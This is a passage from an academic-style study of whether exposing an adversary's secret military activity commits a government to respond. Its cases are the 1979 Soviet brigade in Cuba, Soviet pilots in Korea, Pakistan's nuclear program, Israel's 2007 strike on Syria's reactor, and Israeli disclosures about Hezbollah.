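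The pressure on Carter began before the phrase. In July, Stone had asked for the removal of the command structure, and Church demanded withdrawal on 30 August. Expectations also rose on their own once the subject was public. By 12 September, Senator Henry Jackson, a leading opponent of SALT II, no longer thought withdrawal was enough and also wanted to reverse the Soviet arming of Cuba, according to *U.S., Russians Talk Again on Troops in Cuba* (Bradsher and Gay, 1979). This supports the second link of the commitment claim, that exposure leads people to expect a response, at least among legislators.

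Carter's statement on 7 September that the brigade's presence was unacceptable shaped how officials reasoned. On 17 September he met the National Security Council, his senior foreign policy advisers. According to the State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a National Security Council Meeting*, Vance, Vice President Walter Mondale and Lloyd Cutler, who was managing the SALT II treaty's passage, began from the fact that "We have described this presence as unacceptable." They concluded that if the Soviets refused to cooperate, the United States would have to change the unacceptable status quo by itself. Without the 7 September statement, Carter could have told the country that Senator Frank Church was exaggerating, but after making it he could not call the brigade tolerable without contradicting himself.

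Exposing the brigade seems to explain why the Senate demanded that Carter do something, and declaring it unacceptable seems to explain most of the embarrassment when he did so little. This case can't be used to estimate the carry-over share, s, because it combines the exposure with that declaration and with Carter's earlier pledge about Soviet bases.

By 17 September, Moscow had ruled out withdrawing the brigade. Yet Carter said again at a town meeting in Queens on 25 September that the status quo had to change, which made it harder for him to back down. Soviet commentators described his tone as that of an ultimatum.

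### Why Moscow did not yield

The first Soviet reply came within hours of Vance's press conference and described the unit as a training center that had existed in Cuba for 17 years. In *Memorandum From Marshall Brement of the National Security Council Staff*, Brement noted that the message could have been much more polemical and thought Moscow might be looking for a way out.

The reply closely followed one that the Cubans had suggested. *Soviet Ambassador to Cuba Vorotnikov, Memorandum of Conversation with Raul Castro* (Vorotnikov, 1979) records that Raúl Castro, Fidel's brother, proposed saying that a "symbolic Soviet combat unit", created as a training center, had been in Cuba for 17 years. He did not want to deny that it existed, because Washington might take a denial to mean that Cuba and the Soviet Union had given up their right to have such a center. He also insisted that the Americans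 had known about the brigade for a long time.

When talks began, Dobrynin asked Vance whether the force threatened the United States and whether it violated any Soviet-American understanding. The Americans answered honestly that it did neither, which left Vance with hardly any argument except that the Senate was upset.

On 17 September Dobrynin delivered a formal refusal to withdraw the personnel. Vance then suggested smaller steps in an off-the-record conversation, described in an attachment to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Moscow might abolish the brigade's headquarters or transfer tanks and artillery out of Soviet control. Vance thought such steps would not require the Soviets to back down.

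Vance made a fuller offer to Andrei Gromyko, still the Soviet foreign minister, in New York in the last week of September. The Soviets would eliminate the headquarters, remove the equipment that gave the unit its combat capability, and stop field exercises. They could present this as their own decision, with no formal agreement, and Washington would declare the matter closed. This was the kind of quiet retreat that private threats make possible in Kurizaki's model, but Vance offered it after the brigade had been in the headlines for a month.

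Gromyko refused. He mocked the Americans for drawing conclusions from changes in the unit's training, comparing this to inferring a new military situation from the width of soldiers' trousers. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from New York also records him saying that he could see Vance was in a "delicate situation", but that American statements had created it and Americans would have to find the way out. He suggested that they publish the Soviet description of the training center and say they had taken note of it. If the two countries began adjusting to each other's domestic squabbles, he said, both would lose control of foreign policy.

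This fits poorly with the fourth link of the commitment claim, under which a target that sees the discloser's domestic pressure has a reason to yield. Gromyko saw the pressure clearly, but he did not infer that Carter would use force, and he had no interest in saving him from embarrassment. Vance's strongest warning was that failure to settle the matter would kill SALT II. Moscow wanted the treaty, but Carter wanted it at least as much, so the warning gave Vance little leverage.

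The fifth link is that the target's own audience may make retreat difficult. There is little sign that the Soviet public did so, and if anything Moscow was keeping it calm. FBIS, the US government's monitor of foreign broadcasts, reported in *Moscow's Reaction to President Carter's 1 October TV Address* (1979) that Soviet media ignored Carter's "not acceptable" statement and avoided criticizing him by name until after his remarks in Queens.

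When news of the brigade broke, Havana was hosting a summit of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of countries that claimed to belong to neither superpower's camp. Carter told congressional leaders that exposing the brigade at that moment would usefully embarrass Castro. But the timing also meant that Castro could not be seen to take orders from Washington in front of dozens of visiting governments. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, agreed to clear its answer to Carter with Castro before sending it. In the Wilson Center's *CPSU CC Politburo Decision with Brezhnev-Carter Hotline Correspondence* (1979), a note beside the paragraph on the training center makes the wording conditional on Castro's opinion.

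But Soviet leaders may have refused simply because they thought the complaint was absurd. Brezhnev told the Politburo on 27 September that the Americans had "dreamed up" the brigade, according to the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Minutes of CPSU CC Politburo Meeting (excerpt)* (1979), and the Soviets advised Carter in their reply to "drop this version". If they believed they had done nothing new, they might have refused in private as well. The State Department had raised the question of a brigade structure with the Soviets in July, apparently without result.

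Two earlier disputes over Soviet forces in Cuba went better for Washington. In 1970 the Nixon administration dealt privately with a Soviet submarine base at Cienfuegos. *Cool Hand Nuke* (Crall and Martin, 2012) argues that the base was potentially graver than the 1962 missiles and that quiet diplomacy removed it just as successfully. When Soviet MiG-23 fighters appeared in Cuba in 1978, Carter approved a message that more of the ground-attack version would have "a serious, adverse effect" on relations (*Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Brzezinski)*), but the planes already there could stay.

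Secrecy only partly explains the difference. The Cienfuegos base was new, and the United States sent the MiG message to prevent an increase. The brigade was neither new nor growing, so it would have been the hardest of the three to remove by any method.

### What officials thought they could still do

The meeting of 17 September was held before Vance had presented any specific steps to Moscow. Brown and Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, already thought Vance would probably fail. The advisers disagreed about what should follow if he did. Vance, Mondale and Cutler wanted to confine the response to Cuba, with more surveillance and more troops at the American base at Guantánamo. They could then tell the Senate that they had corrected the situation and return to the treaty.

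Brown and Brzezinski thought the public would dismiss this as cosmetic. They preferred broader measures, such as a larger defense budget. They thought the worst outcome would be a response that fell between the two positions, which the public, Congress and the Democratic Party would all criticize.

Carter made decisions in the belief that the brigade's exposure had left him little time. He had recently visited Southern states after a hurricane, and conversations with senators there had persuaded him that people wanted stronger action than his contacts in Washington suggested. He told the meeting that the public would not give the administration "more than a couple of weeks to act". He offered no polls, and Vance, Mondale and Cutler still preferred to follow the Senate's cautious majority leader, Robert Byrd, but most of those present shared Carter's assessment.

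Publicity also limited what Carter could offer Moscow. He wanted a list of proposals he could show Congress, so he was doubtful about adding demands that Vance could later trade away. Others at the meeting urged him to negotiate in secret. In private talks, Vance could have started with larger demands and settled for less without anyone at home counting the concessions.

Carter asked his staff to review twelve possible measures in case the Soviets refused. These included neither an attack on the brigade nor a blockade. Force would have risked a war over troops who, by the administration's own account, threatened nobody. In the terms of the bargaining models, the cost of fighting was so high that no plausible audience cost could have produced lock-in. Under pressure to respond, officials looked for substitutes. Brown and the Air Force's chief of staff favored resuming SR-71 spy plane flights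 over Cuba as a strong gesture, although Turner told them there was no intelligence need for the flights.

Public expectations kept rising while the advisers argued. On 21 September, Brzezinski spoke of unspecified "consequences" if negotiations failed, and two days later a *New York Times* columnist described possible retaliation, including military aid to China. *Carter team sets line on Cuba brigade* (The Press, 1979) reported that by the end of the month, one of the elder statesmen Carter had consulted was hinting that the president had ruled out a military response.

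On 1 October Carter (1979), in *Peace and National Security*, his televised address, announced what he would do instead.

| Considered on 17 September | In the speech of 1 October |
|---|---|
| Better intelligence on Cuba and renewed SR-71 flights | More surveillance of Cuba, with no mention of the SR-71 |
| Reinforcing Guantánamo | Forces to stay there, regular exercises in the region and a new military headquarters in Florida |
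| A "Carter Doctrine" for the Caribbean | A pledge to help any country in the hemisphere that asked for protection from Soviet or Cuban forces |
| A larger presence in the Indian Ocean | A statement that the navy had already reinforced its presence there |
| A bigger defense budget, registration for the draft and a change to the ban on aid to fighters in Angola | Nothing new |
| More sales to China, publicity for visits to China and denial of trade privileges to the Soviet Union | Nothing |
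| Delaying the Senate vote on SALT II | An appeal to ratify the treaty |

Carter chose a response close to what Vance wanted. It contained no retaliation against the Soviet Union, and some of its military measures were already scheduled. He reported Soviet assurances that the unit was a training center and would remain one, which he took to mean that Moscow would not enlarge it or give it new capabilities. This was a small gain, similar to the limit he had sought on the MiGs. Had he stated this aim from the beginning, the same result would have looked like a modest success.

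He also reversed the previous month's emphasis. He said the greatest danger to American security was the breakdown of efforts to prevent nuclear war, and "certainly not the two or three thousand Soviet troops in Cuba".

### What the retreat cost

The third link of the commitment claim, that the public punishes a leader who does not act, is the hardest to test here. Carter's approval rating had sunk to around 30 percent that summer, which left little room for it to fall. It then rose sharply after Iranian militants took American hostages in Tehran in early November. The low starting point and the later rise obscure any effect the brigade had on voters.

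A British newspaper called the outcome a self-inflicted technical knockout, and Oberdorfer found that Carter's friends and foes agreed almost unanimously that he had mishandled the affair. Much of this criticism concerned incompetence, including the bungled announcement and the careless use of the word "combat", and would have applied even if Carter had promised nothing.

It is also hard to tell from the 1980 election whether the retreat hurt Carter. Ronald Reagan, preparing to run for president, had said that Washington should stop communicating with Moscow until the troops left, according to *The Other Cuba Crisis That Rocked Russia and America* in The National Interest. Carter lost to him heavily, but by then voters also blamed Carter for the hostage crisis and high inflation. Church and Stone failed to win new terms that year too, even though they had raised the alarm about the brigade.

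The damage to SALT II is easier to trace. Time reported that Senate opinion had been moving toward the treaty before the August recess. Church's committee was due to finish by mid-October, with about a month of debate before the vote. After news of the brigade broke, Church interrupted the hearings and Byrd began talking about a delay until December or later.

These delays began in the first days of September, while Carter was still demanding change, so they can't be a punishment for backing down and don't count as an audience cost. Exposure gave the treaty's opponents a new argument and led its nominal sponsor to delay it as leverage.

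SALT II started moving through the Senate again after the retreat. Church, who had set the terms of the dispute, also backed down. He dropped his demand for withdrawal and on 11 October proposed that the Senate approve the treaty on condition that the president affirm that Soviet forces in Cuba were "not engaged in a combat role". His committee approved the treaty by 9 votes to 6 on 9 November.

In late December, the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and in January Carter asked the Senate to put off the treaty vote, which never took place. The Cold War International History Project's *US-Cuban Relations and the Cold War, 1976-81* credits the brigade affair with sidetracking the treaty, which is a fair description of the autumn. Without the affair, the Senate might have voted before the invasion ended the treaty's chances. The treaty might still have fallen short of the 67 votes it needed,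 since several senators wanted more defense spending first.

The affair damaged trust in Moscow, where Soviet leaders suspected Carter of bad faith. The records now available do not show them concluding that he made empty threats, which is what theories of credibility would predict. Gromyko told Vance that either intelligence officials had badly misled the administration or it had invented the whole matter for reasons he could not understand. Vance protested that the dispute could only hurt both countries, but a Soviet official who believed that the brigade had been in plain view for 17 years had little reason to accept an innocent explanation.

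China's state media depicted the Carter administration as vacillating. On 16 September, two weeks before Carter's speech, the Xinhua news agency described Vance's talks with Dobrynin as a face-saving device for escaping the consequences of earlier statements. Beijing had a motive to say this because it was hostile to both Moscow and SALT II, but it had still identified the administration's problem.

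### The exercises of February 1980

In February 1980 the brigade held another field exercise. At a White House meeting on 28 February, Brown said the exercise was not fundamentally different from what the Soviets had done before. Brzezinski answered that the administration had expected them not to do it, and Brown replied that the public had not expected to see any difference. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting*, Cutler recalled that the Americans had "certainly" told Dobrynin not to hold such exercises, and Vance thought Moscow might be sending a signal.

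The officials gave themselves about a day to decide what to tell the public. They did not discuss new demands on Moscow. Cutler worried about Church's condition because the president might one day have to affirm that the brigade had no combat role. He thought the biggest problem would be whether the brigade was a combat unit engaged in a combat exercise, and Brzezinski expected reporters to press the same point.

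An exercise by the Soviet brigade in August 1979 had led to the finding that set off the dispute. By February 1980, relations with Moscow were far worse, and the Defense Intelligence Agency still counted a Soviet combat brigade in Cuba when it briefed the Inter-American Affairs Subcommittee's hearing *Impact of Cuban-Soviet Ties in the Western Hemisphere* that year. But a statement to reporters on 29 February said only that elements of the brigade were holding "another of their periodic training exercises". Contrary to the assumption in Fearon's model, the pressure on Carter rose for about a month and then eased, although nothing in Cuba had changed.

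## Governments that kept quiet: Korea, Pakistan and Syria

Carter's advisers spent September 1979 looking for a way out of a dispute that official confirmation had turned into a crisis. If exposure often turns disputes into crises, we would expect some governments to have kept a rival's secret so they could choose not to act. Silence alone is weak evidence of this motive, because a government may also keep quiet to protect its sources or to give the rival room to back down. In the cases of Korea, Pakistan and Syria, officials either explained their silence or acted in ways that make some explanations unlikely.

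None of these secrets was complete, and the governments were mainly withholding official confirmation. American pilots in Korea heard Russian on the radio, Pakistan's best-known nuclear scientist boasted to a journalist, and Syria's own news agency reported the Israeli planes.

### Korea, 1950–53

Soviet fighter units began flying combat missions near the border between China and North Korea in November 1950, soon after Chinese troops entered the war. Stalin sent them because China had no air force able to protect the bridges its army depended on, but he did not want a war with the United States. The historian Kathryn Weathersby describes his precautions in American RadioWorks' *Avoiding World War III*. The planes carried Chinese markings, and the pilots wore Chinese uniforms and had orders to speak Korean on the radio. They also stayed away from territory held by United Nations forces, where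 the enemy could have identified a pilot who was shot down.

Schuessler, in the H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable, puts the Soviet deployment in Korea at 40,000 to 70,000 personnel. Its crews shot down 1,097 enemy aircraft, according to Soviet records.

A CIA daily report, *Russian pilots identified in Korean War* (1951), described intercepted conversations in excellent Russian between aircraft and ground radar stations, and called them the first acceptable evidence of Russian pilots in the war. The CIA's *Analysis reveals Soviet pilots engaged in 75 percent of Korean air combat* (1952) reported that Chinese pilots flew only 10 percent of the MiG-15 jets that fought between March and May. In July 1952 a National Intelligence Estimate, *Communist Capabilities and Probable Courses of Action in Korea*, concluded that the United Nations and the Soviet Union were fighting a "de facto air war".

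After returning from the Far East, General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, said publicly that China had become one of the world's major air powers. The Washington Times (2003) notes that pilots serving under him knew that this was not true.

Paul Nitze, who ran the State Department's policy planning staff at the time, later said that officials kept quiet because they did not want a war with the Soviets, and the American public would have demanded retaliation if it had known the facts. Weathersby likewise concludes that Truman kept the secret to prevent an outcry for war. Nitze was speaking long afterward, and people tend to remember their past caution as wisdom, but his account fits what officials did. The need to protect sources explains less, because it would account for hiding the radio intercepts but not for Vandenberg naming China as the enemy in the air. He could have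 stayed silent about the pilots' nationality, or attributed the news to American airmen who had heard Russian themselves.

In *Secret Wars*, Carson uses this air war as a leading example of enemies keeping each other's secrets. He argues that secrecy spares both governments pressure from hawks at home and also lets the enemies signal to each other. By hiding his pilots and keeping them in the north, Stalin indicated that he wanted to help China without starting a general war, and Truman indicated by his silence that he would accept those limits. Carson told E-International Relations that exposing such activity signals that the exposer doesn't care much about the limits.

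The public reaction Nitze feared would not have been an audience cost, because Truman had made no promise about Soviet pilots. Truman would have had good reason to say nothing even with a carry-over share of 0.

### What Carson's reviewers dispute

According to Schuessler, Carson's explanation fits both the outcome and the reasoning in 12 of the book's 16 interventions. He still sees a tension in it, because large-scale war has to be so bad that every major power wants to avoid it, yet so hard to avoid that they go to great lengths to prevent it. He asks why hawks would have so much influence if everyone agreed that a wider war would be a disaster. He suspects that modest stakes explain more than Carson allows, and that governments fight in secret over things they could accept losing. On this view, Carson's logic would offer little guidance to a government that thought a rival's program threatened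 its existence.

The political scientist Jessica Weeks, another contributor to the roundtable, doubts that elected leaders can keep such secrets safely, because a president looks weak if he seems to ignore a threat and dishonest if the press catches him hiding it. Carson accepts that he paid too little attention to the appearance of weakness, but answers that leaders can pair a visible, limited response with a hidden one and reassure hawkish legislators in closed briefings. Sending an army to Korea had partly protected Truman in this way. But less than two weeks after the intercept report of March 1951, he dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, who wanted to widen the war. An announcement that Soviet pilots were attacking American planes would have given MacArthur's supporters a powerful argument.

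Weeks also finds part of the theory nearly circular. Carson expects a government to keep a rival's secret when other governments are keeping it too, but this doesn't explain why the others keep it. Weeks adds that leaders choose the risky interventions that later make secrecy attractive. Carson replies that no leader controls the risk alone, because it also depends on how opponents and third countries respond.

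Reiter adds a military explanation for why states intervene openly or covertly. A covert force has to be fairly small, and China needed hundreds of thousands of troops to save North Korea, so it could not have hidden its army. This helps explain why Stalin could hide his role when Mao Zedong could not, but it doesn't explain why Washington helped Stalin hide it.

Winter-Levy (2019), in *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret*, asks how to judge democratic leaders who deceive the public out of a reasonable desire to avoid a wider war. The question is serious in the case of Korea because Americans were paying for the war and dying in it while their government misled them about who was shooting down their planes.

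Silence may also have made intervention less risky for Moscow. Carson calls this a moral hazard, because a government that trusts its enemy not to expose it has less reason to stay out. The 1952 intelligence estimate judged that Soviet leaders almost certainly thought they could commit more air power, by the methods they were already using, without serious risk of a wider war, and that they would see a grave risk of global war in sending Soviet-manned aircraft over UN-held territory. The estimate did not attribute either belief to American silence, but an enemy that expected exposure would presumably have been more cautious.

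Weathersby says Stalin wanted to hand the air war over to Chinese and North Korean pilots as quickly as he could train them. The arrangement allowed him to do that without anyone seeing a Soviet retreat, but no American document cited here shows that Washington kept quiet for this purpose.

American officials became less discreet about Soviet pilots soon after the armistice of July 1953. That September, the commander of the US Fifth Air Force told reporters that whole formations of Russian-manned MiGs had fought American jets, according to the news report *Soviet Pilots in Korea*. The intercepts stayed secret for decades, but once the fighting had stopped, angry voters could no longer push the government to widen the air campaign. The timing fits fear of escalation better than a general wish to conceal what American intelligence knew.

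### Pakistan, 1985–90

No law required Truman to say who was flying the MiGs in Korea, but Congress required Presidents Reagan and George H. W. Bush to certify every year that Pakistan did not have a nuclear bomb, and set a penalty if they could not.

The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in April 1979 over its secret uranium enrichment plant. Eight months later the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Pakistan became the route for American weapons to the Afghan resistance. Brzezinski told Carter at once that nonproliferation could no longer dictate policy toward Pakistan. In 1981 Congress waived the aid restriction, and the Reagan administration offered Pakistan $3.2 billion over six years.

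Members of Congress who worried about a Pakistani bomb wanted a condition on the aid. Senators Alan Cranston and John Glenn proposed ending aid unless the president could certify that Pakistan neither had a nuclear device nor was developing one. The president could not truthfully have certified that, and the administration's allies in the Senate substituted a milder text, which became law in 1985 as the Pressler Amendment, named after Senator Larry Pressler of South Dakota. It barred aid and arms sales in any fiscal year unless the president certified in writing that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device and that the aid would significantly reduce the risk of its getting one.

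A government that learns of a secret program can usually say nothing. The Pressler Amendment took that option away from the American president. To keep aid going to Pakistan, he had to declare each year that Pakistan did not have a nuclear device. The aid stopped if he found that it had one or if he made no finding, and he could not waive the cutoff.

| What the president did | Effect on aid to Pakistan |
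|---|---|
| Certified that Pakistan had no device and that aid reduced the risk | Continued |
| Said nothing | Stopped |
| Found that Pakistan had a device | Stopped |

The Pressler Amendment bound the president to respond, a role that the commitment claim assigns to voters. It also set the response in advance as a cutoff of aid, so an official finding could not pull the United States into a war. In that respect it was a much safer commitment than a red line backed by force, although the president could not choose when to use it.

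Reagan certified every year from 1985 to 1988 that Pakistan had no nuclear device, even as evidence of its weapons program grew. In a private letter in September 1984, he had warned Pakistan's military ruler, Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, not to enrich uranium above 5 percent, well below the level needed for a bomb. American officials later concluded that Pakistan had exceeded that limit, yet the aid continued. Reagan lost nothing at home by failing to enforce the limit, because voters didn't know about it. In the bargaining models, private warnings are weak for this reason.

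In March 1987 the London *Observer* published an interview in which Abdul Qadeer Khan, the head of the enrichment program, indicated that Pakistan had the bomb. Zia then told *Time* that Pakistan could build one whenever it wanted. In July, American customs agents arrested a Pakistani-born Canadian, Arshad Pervez, who had tried to buy a special steel used in enrichment equipment. Reagan certified again that December.

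The administration based its defense on the word "possess". The law's test was whether Pakistan had a device, which officials distinguished from having the ability to make one. Under this reading, a country could meet the test by keeping the parts of a bomb separate. The reading was legally arguable because Congress had rejected the version of the law that would also have covered development.

The Pervez case fell under a different law, the Solarz Amendment, which ended aid to countries that illegally obtained American goods for a nuclear device but allowed the president to waive the penalty. The waiver let Reagan acknowledge in January 1988 that the law applied without ending aid. The Pressler Amendment had no waiver, so the pressure to continue aid became pressure to find that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device.

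Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989, and that October Bush certified once more that Pakistan had no nuclear device. This is evidence against the idea that Washington dropped Pakistan as soon as it no longer needed it. However, a Soviet-backed government still held Kabul, and Prime Minister Benazir Bhutto had assured Congress in June that Pakistan neither had nor intended to make a bomb. In 1990, during a dangerous dispute with India over Kashmir, American intelligence concluded that Pakistan had gone further, including by shaping uranium metal into bomb cores. That October Bush did not certify, and aid and arms deliveries stopped, including deliveries of F-16 fighters for which Pakistan had already paid a good deal of money.

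The end of the Soviet occupation of Afghanistan and the advance of Pakistan's nuclear program both gave Washington reason to cut off aid, and they came too close together to separate their effects. The earlier years are easier to interpret. Washington refused to confirm the program officially, even though Khan and Zia had boasted in public and American envoys had already confronted Zia with what they knew. Protecting sources therefore cannot explain most of the reluctance. The refusal is consistent with a government trying to avoid a commitment, because Washington wanted to stay free to supply the Afghan resistance through Pakistan.

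American leaders may also have feared that exposing Pakistan's program would prompt other states to arm. Carson told E-International Relations that this fear kept them quiet about Israel's nuclear program. A formal finding on Pakistan might have strengthened the case in India for a bomb. But India had tested a nuclear device in 1974 and watched Pakistan closely, so it would have learned little from a letter to Congress.

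Certification gave Pakistan room to back away, but Pakistan mostly used it to advance its nuclear program. Its leaders learned from the yearly letters that the United States would tolerate almost anything short of an assembled weapon. Ariel Levite of the Carnegie Endowment described this kind of policy, toward North Korea as well as Pakistan, to Makovsky (2012, *The Silent Strike*) as "too early, too early—oops—too late."

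Keeping quiet also did harm inside the government. Richard Barlow, an analyst who had told a congressional subcommittee in 1987 about Pakistan's illegal purchasing, lost his Pentagon job two years later. He has said that officials were misleading Congress so that aid and aircraft sales could continue. Any law that automatically imposes a large penalty because of an intelligence finding gives officials a motive to interfere with the finding.

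When the United States finally imposed the penalty, it used up most of its leverage at once. Many Pakistanis decided that Americans had cared about their bomb only after the Soviet army had left Afghanistan. In 1992 Pakistan's foreign secretary acknowledged that the country had the components for a device, and in 1998, after India tested again, Pakistan tested its own. An honest finding in 1987 might not have changed this, since the 1979 cutoff hadn't stopped the program either. The United States would have lost its main partner in the Afghan war for an uncertain gain, and Reagan presumably saw it that way.

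### Syria, 2007: an argument about going public

Israel's silence in 2007 served a different purpose, because Prime Minister Ehud Olmert did not want to keep the option of doing nothing. In early March, agents of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, entered the Vienna home of the head of Syria's Atomic Energy Commission and copied the contents of his computer. According to Makovsky, who interviewed about two dozen Israeli and American officials, the agents found roughly three dozen photographs taken inside a building at al-Kibar, near the Euphrates. The building was a nearly finished nuclear reactor of a type that only North Korea had built in the previous 35 years. Olmert promised to destroy it before it started operating, because bombing it afterward could contaminate the river.

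American agencies checked the photographs against satellite images and agreed that it was a reactor. Officials said in *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008) that they believed the reactor was for weapons, since they could see no other use for the plutonium. But they gave that judgment "low confidence" because they had found no reprocessing plant to extract the plutonium and no work on a warhead.

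After the intelligence failure over Iraq, President George W. Bush told Israeli Prime Minister Ehud Olmert that he could not justify attacking a sovereign country unless his own intelligence agencies said it had a weapons program.

Washington's alternative was to expose the reactor. Elliott Abrams, then a deputy national security adviser, recalled that Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice wanted to reveal it and take the matter to the International Atomic Energy Agency and the United Nations, according to The Jerusalem Post's *'New Yorker' reveals details of Syria reactor strike*. In Makovsky's account, Bush decided on 12 July to send an envoy with an ultimatum that President Bashar al-Assad begin dismantling the reactor under the supervision of the Security Council's five permanent members.

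Olmert objected the next morning that Syria would stall until the reactor was running. The Israelis also expected to lose the element of surprise. Abrams asked what would stop Assad, once he knew they had found the reactor, from putting a kindergarten near it or moving in anti-aircraft weapons.

Olmert's objection to the ultimatum was probably sound, because few of Bush's senior advisers favored an American strike. Eliot Cohen, the State Department's counselor, said many of them thought the public would have no patience for a third war in the Middle East. If Assad had refused, Bush would have had to attack against the wishes of most of his senior advisers and probably his voters, or back down on a demand he had made before the Security Council. Exposure would have committed Bush to a confrontation without making him more willing to use force. Meanwhile, the Americans estimated that Syria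 could have started the reactor at any time, though it probably needed weeks or months of testing.

Before the raid, silence preserved surprise, and with it Israel's freedom to attack. It also protected the source, since publishing the photographs would have revealed to Syria whose computer the Mossad had opened. Neither motive had much to do with fear of being committed to act, because Olmert had already decided in March to destroy the reactor and no public reaction could have committed him further.

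### Room for denial

Israeli planes destroyed the reactor just after midnight on 6 September. Israel then said nothing, for a reason its planners had worked out beforehand.

In *The Attack on the Nuclear Reactor in Syria*, published in 2018 by the Israeli research institute INSS, David Siman-Tov and Amos Yadlin, who headed Israeli military intelligence at the time of the raid, explain that Israel kept quiet to leave Assad "room for denial". Assad would not want to tell Syrians that he had failed to defend the reactor, or tell the world that he had broken the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty by building it. If the raid was small and nobody claimed it, he could pretend nothing important had happened and would be under no pressure to avenge it. A public Israeli claim would take that option away.

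The idea depended on Syria's circumstances. Israel had publicly announced its 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor. Iraq did not border Israel, had no ballistic missiles that could reach it, and was already at war with Iran. Syria bordered Israel, had missiles that could reach it, and had watched Israel's army struggle against Hezbollah in Lebanon in 2006. Israeli planners therefore chose a narrow strike with few aircraft, and afterward asked Egypt and Jordan not to comment.

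Bush wanted to reveal the operation after some time had passed, to isolate Syria. He writes in his memoir, *Decision Points*, that Olmert asked for total secrecy to avoid backing Assad into a corner and forcing him to retaliate. American officials divided again, but switched sides on exposure. Vice President Dick Cheney, who had favored an attack, now wanted to expose North Korea's part in the project. Rice had wanted to expose the reactor while it was standing, but she was negotiating with North Korea over its own nuclear program and successfully argued for honoring Israel's request. Her change of position suggests that officials choose exposure or silence depending on which negotiation they are trying to protect.

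Assad behaved much as the Israelis had predicted. Syria's news agency said that air defenses had driven off Israeli planes, which dropped munitions on empty land. Three weeks later Assad told the BBC that the planes had hit an unused military building, and he reserved the right to retaliate, though not necessarily "bomb for bomb". His ambassador to the United Nations still insisted that nothing had been bombed. Andrew Tabler, an American analyst then living in Damascus, told Makovsky that Syrians believed the regime. Syria demolished what remained of the building on 10 October, and Assad never retaliated.

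This is the best evidence in any of the three cases that silence can help a rival back away. But it is only one case, and the people who describe the plan are mostly those who can take credit for it. Assad had stayed out of the war in 2006, so he may have held back because he thought he would lose a fight with Israel. According to Ynetnews, the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, was sure that Assad would go to war if American bombers destroyed the reactor. That forecast was about a different attacker and probably a more visible attack, so it doesn't show that silence caused Assad's restraint.

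Israel kept quiet about both Syria's reactor and its own attack on it, and the attack was the more dangerous of the two to reveal. Assad might have gone to war over the humiliation of Israeli planes crossing his country and destroying something valuable. Exposing an intact reactor would have embarrassed him in a different way, and he would have had no dead workers to avenge. The case therefore supports the claim that publicity can make a leader fight back after a defeat. It is weaker evidence about whether publicity would have stopped him from closing the reactor, because nobody asked him to close it.

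### What the April 2008 briefing changed

On 24 April 2008 American officials showed Congress and reporters a video with the photographs. They gave the same explanation for the delay that Olmert had given Bush. In the *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor*, they said Syria would have felt "great pressure to retaliate" if the news had come out with official confirmation. They now thought that danger had receded. They hoped disclosure would push North Korea to account for its nuclear exports, remind other governments how easily Iran could hide a program, and help them put pressure on Syria.

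Domestic politics influenced the timing. The administration had told only 22 members of Congress in the autumn of 2007. On the day of the briefing, Silvestre Reyes, the Democratic chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, complained in *Statement by Chairman Reyes on Destruction of Syrian Nuclear Facility* (2008) that he had spent eight months asking it to inform the whole committee. Congressional aides quoted in The Washington Times' *Nuclear disclosure* (2008) thought the administration wanted to release the bad news about North Korea before critics could use it against a weak agreement.

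The briefing made Assad's denials much less plausible abroad, but he kept making them. Associated Press (2008) reported that he asked a Qatari newspaper whether anyone would leave a nuclear site without anti-aircraft guns. He did not retaliate, and the indirect peace talks with Israel that had begun that February continued until Israel's war in Gaza in December. Either his ability to deny plausibly had mattered only in the first weeks, when tempers were high, or he had never intended to fight. His denial may also have satisfied Syrians, whatever Americans said.

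The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties* describes a tentative understanding under which North Korea would not deny the American account. North Korea therefore did not have to confess, and the talks could continue.

Israel had already destroyed the Syrian reactor when American officials disclosed it, so the disclosure carried little risk of committing the United States to act. For the same reason, the case cannot show whether exposing a program obliges a government to stop it. American officials could call the reactor a threat to regional peace without being asked what they would do about it. They could also publish photographs they had once guarded closely, although they still refused to say how they had acquired them.

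The seven months of silence mainly hurt the inspectors. Syria used the time to demolish the building, remove equipment and bury the site. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency got a one-day visit in June 2008. They found particles of processed uranium and later reported graphite, but Syria explained or denied each finding. The agency did not conclude until 2011 that the building was "very likely" a reactor. In June of that year its board reported Syria to the Security Council, which Bush had wanted to involve in 2007, but the council took no action.

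## Exposure without a promise of force: Israel, Ukraine and cyber accusations

In 2007 Israel said nothing in public about Syria's reactor or its own attack on it. In 2010 it began publishing its enemies' military secrets, a change that Ofek Riemer and Daniel Sobelman, both veterans of Israeli military intelligence, describe in *Coercive disclosure*. That year the army released a map of the positions that Hezbollah, the Iranian-backed armed group, held in one Lebanese village. The next year officials gave the *Washington Post* a map of 950 Hezbollah installations, many of which Israel would have bombed if war had broken out that day.

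The strongest evidence against the claim that exposure obliges a government to act if the target carries on comes from Israel and the United States. For years Israel avoided both attacking and being seen to back down by publishing more, though under this claim it should have had to choose between them many times. The United States later exposed Russia's plans to invade Ukraine without fighting Russia, and it has accused foreign governments of dozens of cyber operations without going to war over any of them.

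### Hezbollah's missile sites, 2017–19

In 2017 the head of Israeli military intelligence, Herzi Halevi, told a security conference that Iran was trying to set up factories for precision weapons in Lebanon and Yemen. Hezbollah already had a large stock of rockets, but most were too inaccurate to hit a particular air base or power station. Halevi added that Israel could not "remain indifferent". This went further than exposure alone and resembled Carter's "not acceptable".

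News outlets then reported that Israel might bomb the factories and that the cabinet was debating it. The resulting war scare peaked during a military exercise in early September. Later that month the army's chief of staff, Gadi Eizenkot, said that no precision weapons in Lebanon threatened Israel's strategic assets. Riemer and Sobelman take this to mean that the project had stalled or was not yet dangerous. Eizenkot's statement also gave the government a reason not to attack that Israeli voters could not easily check.

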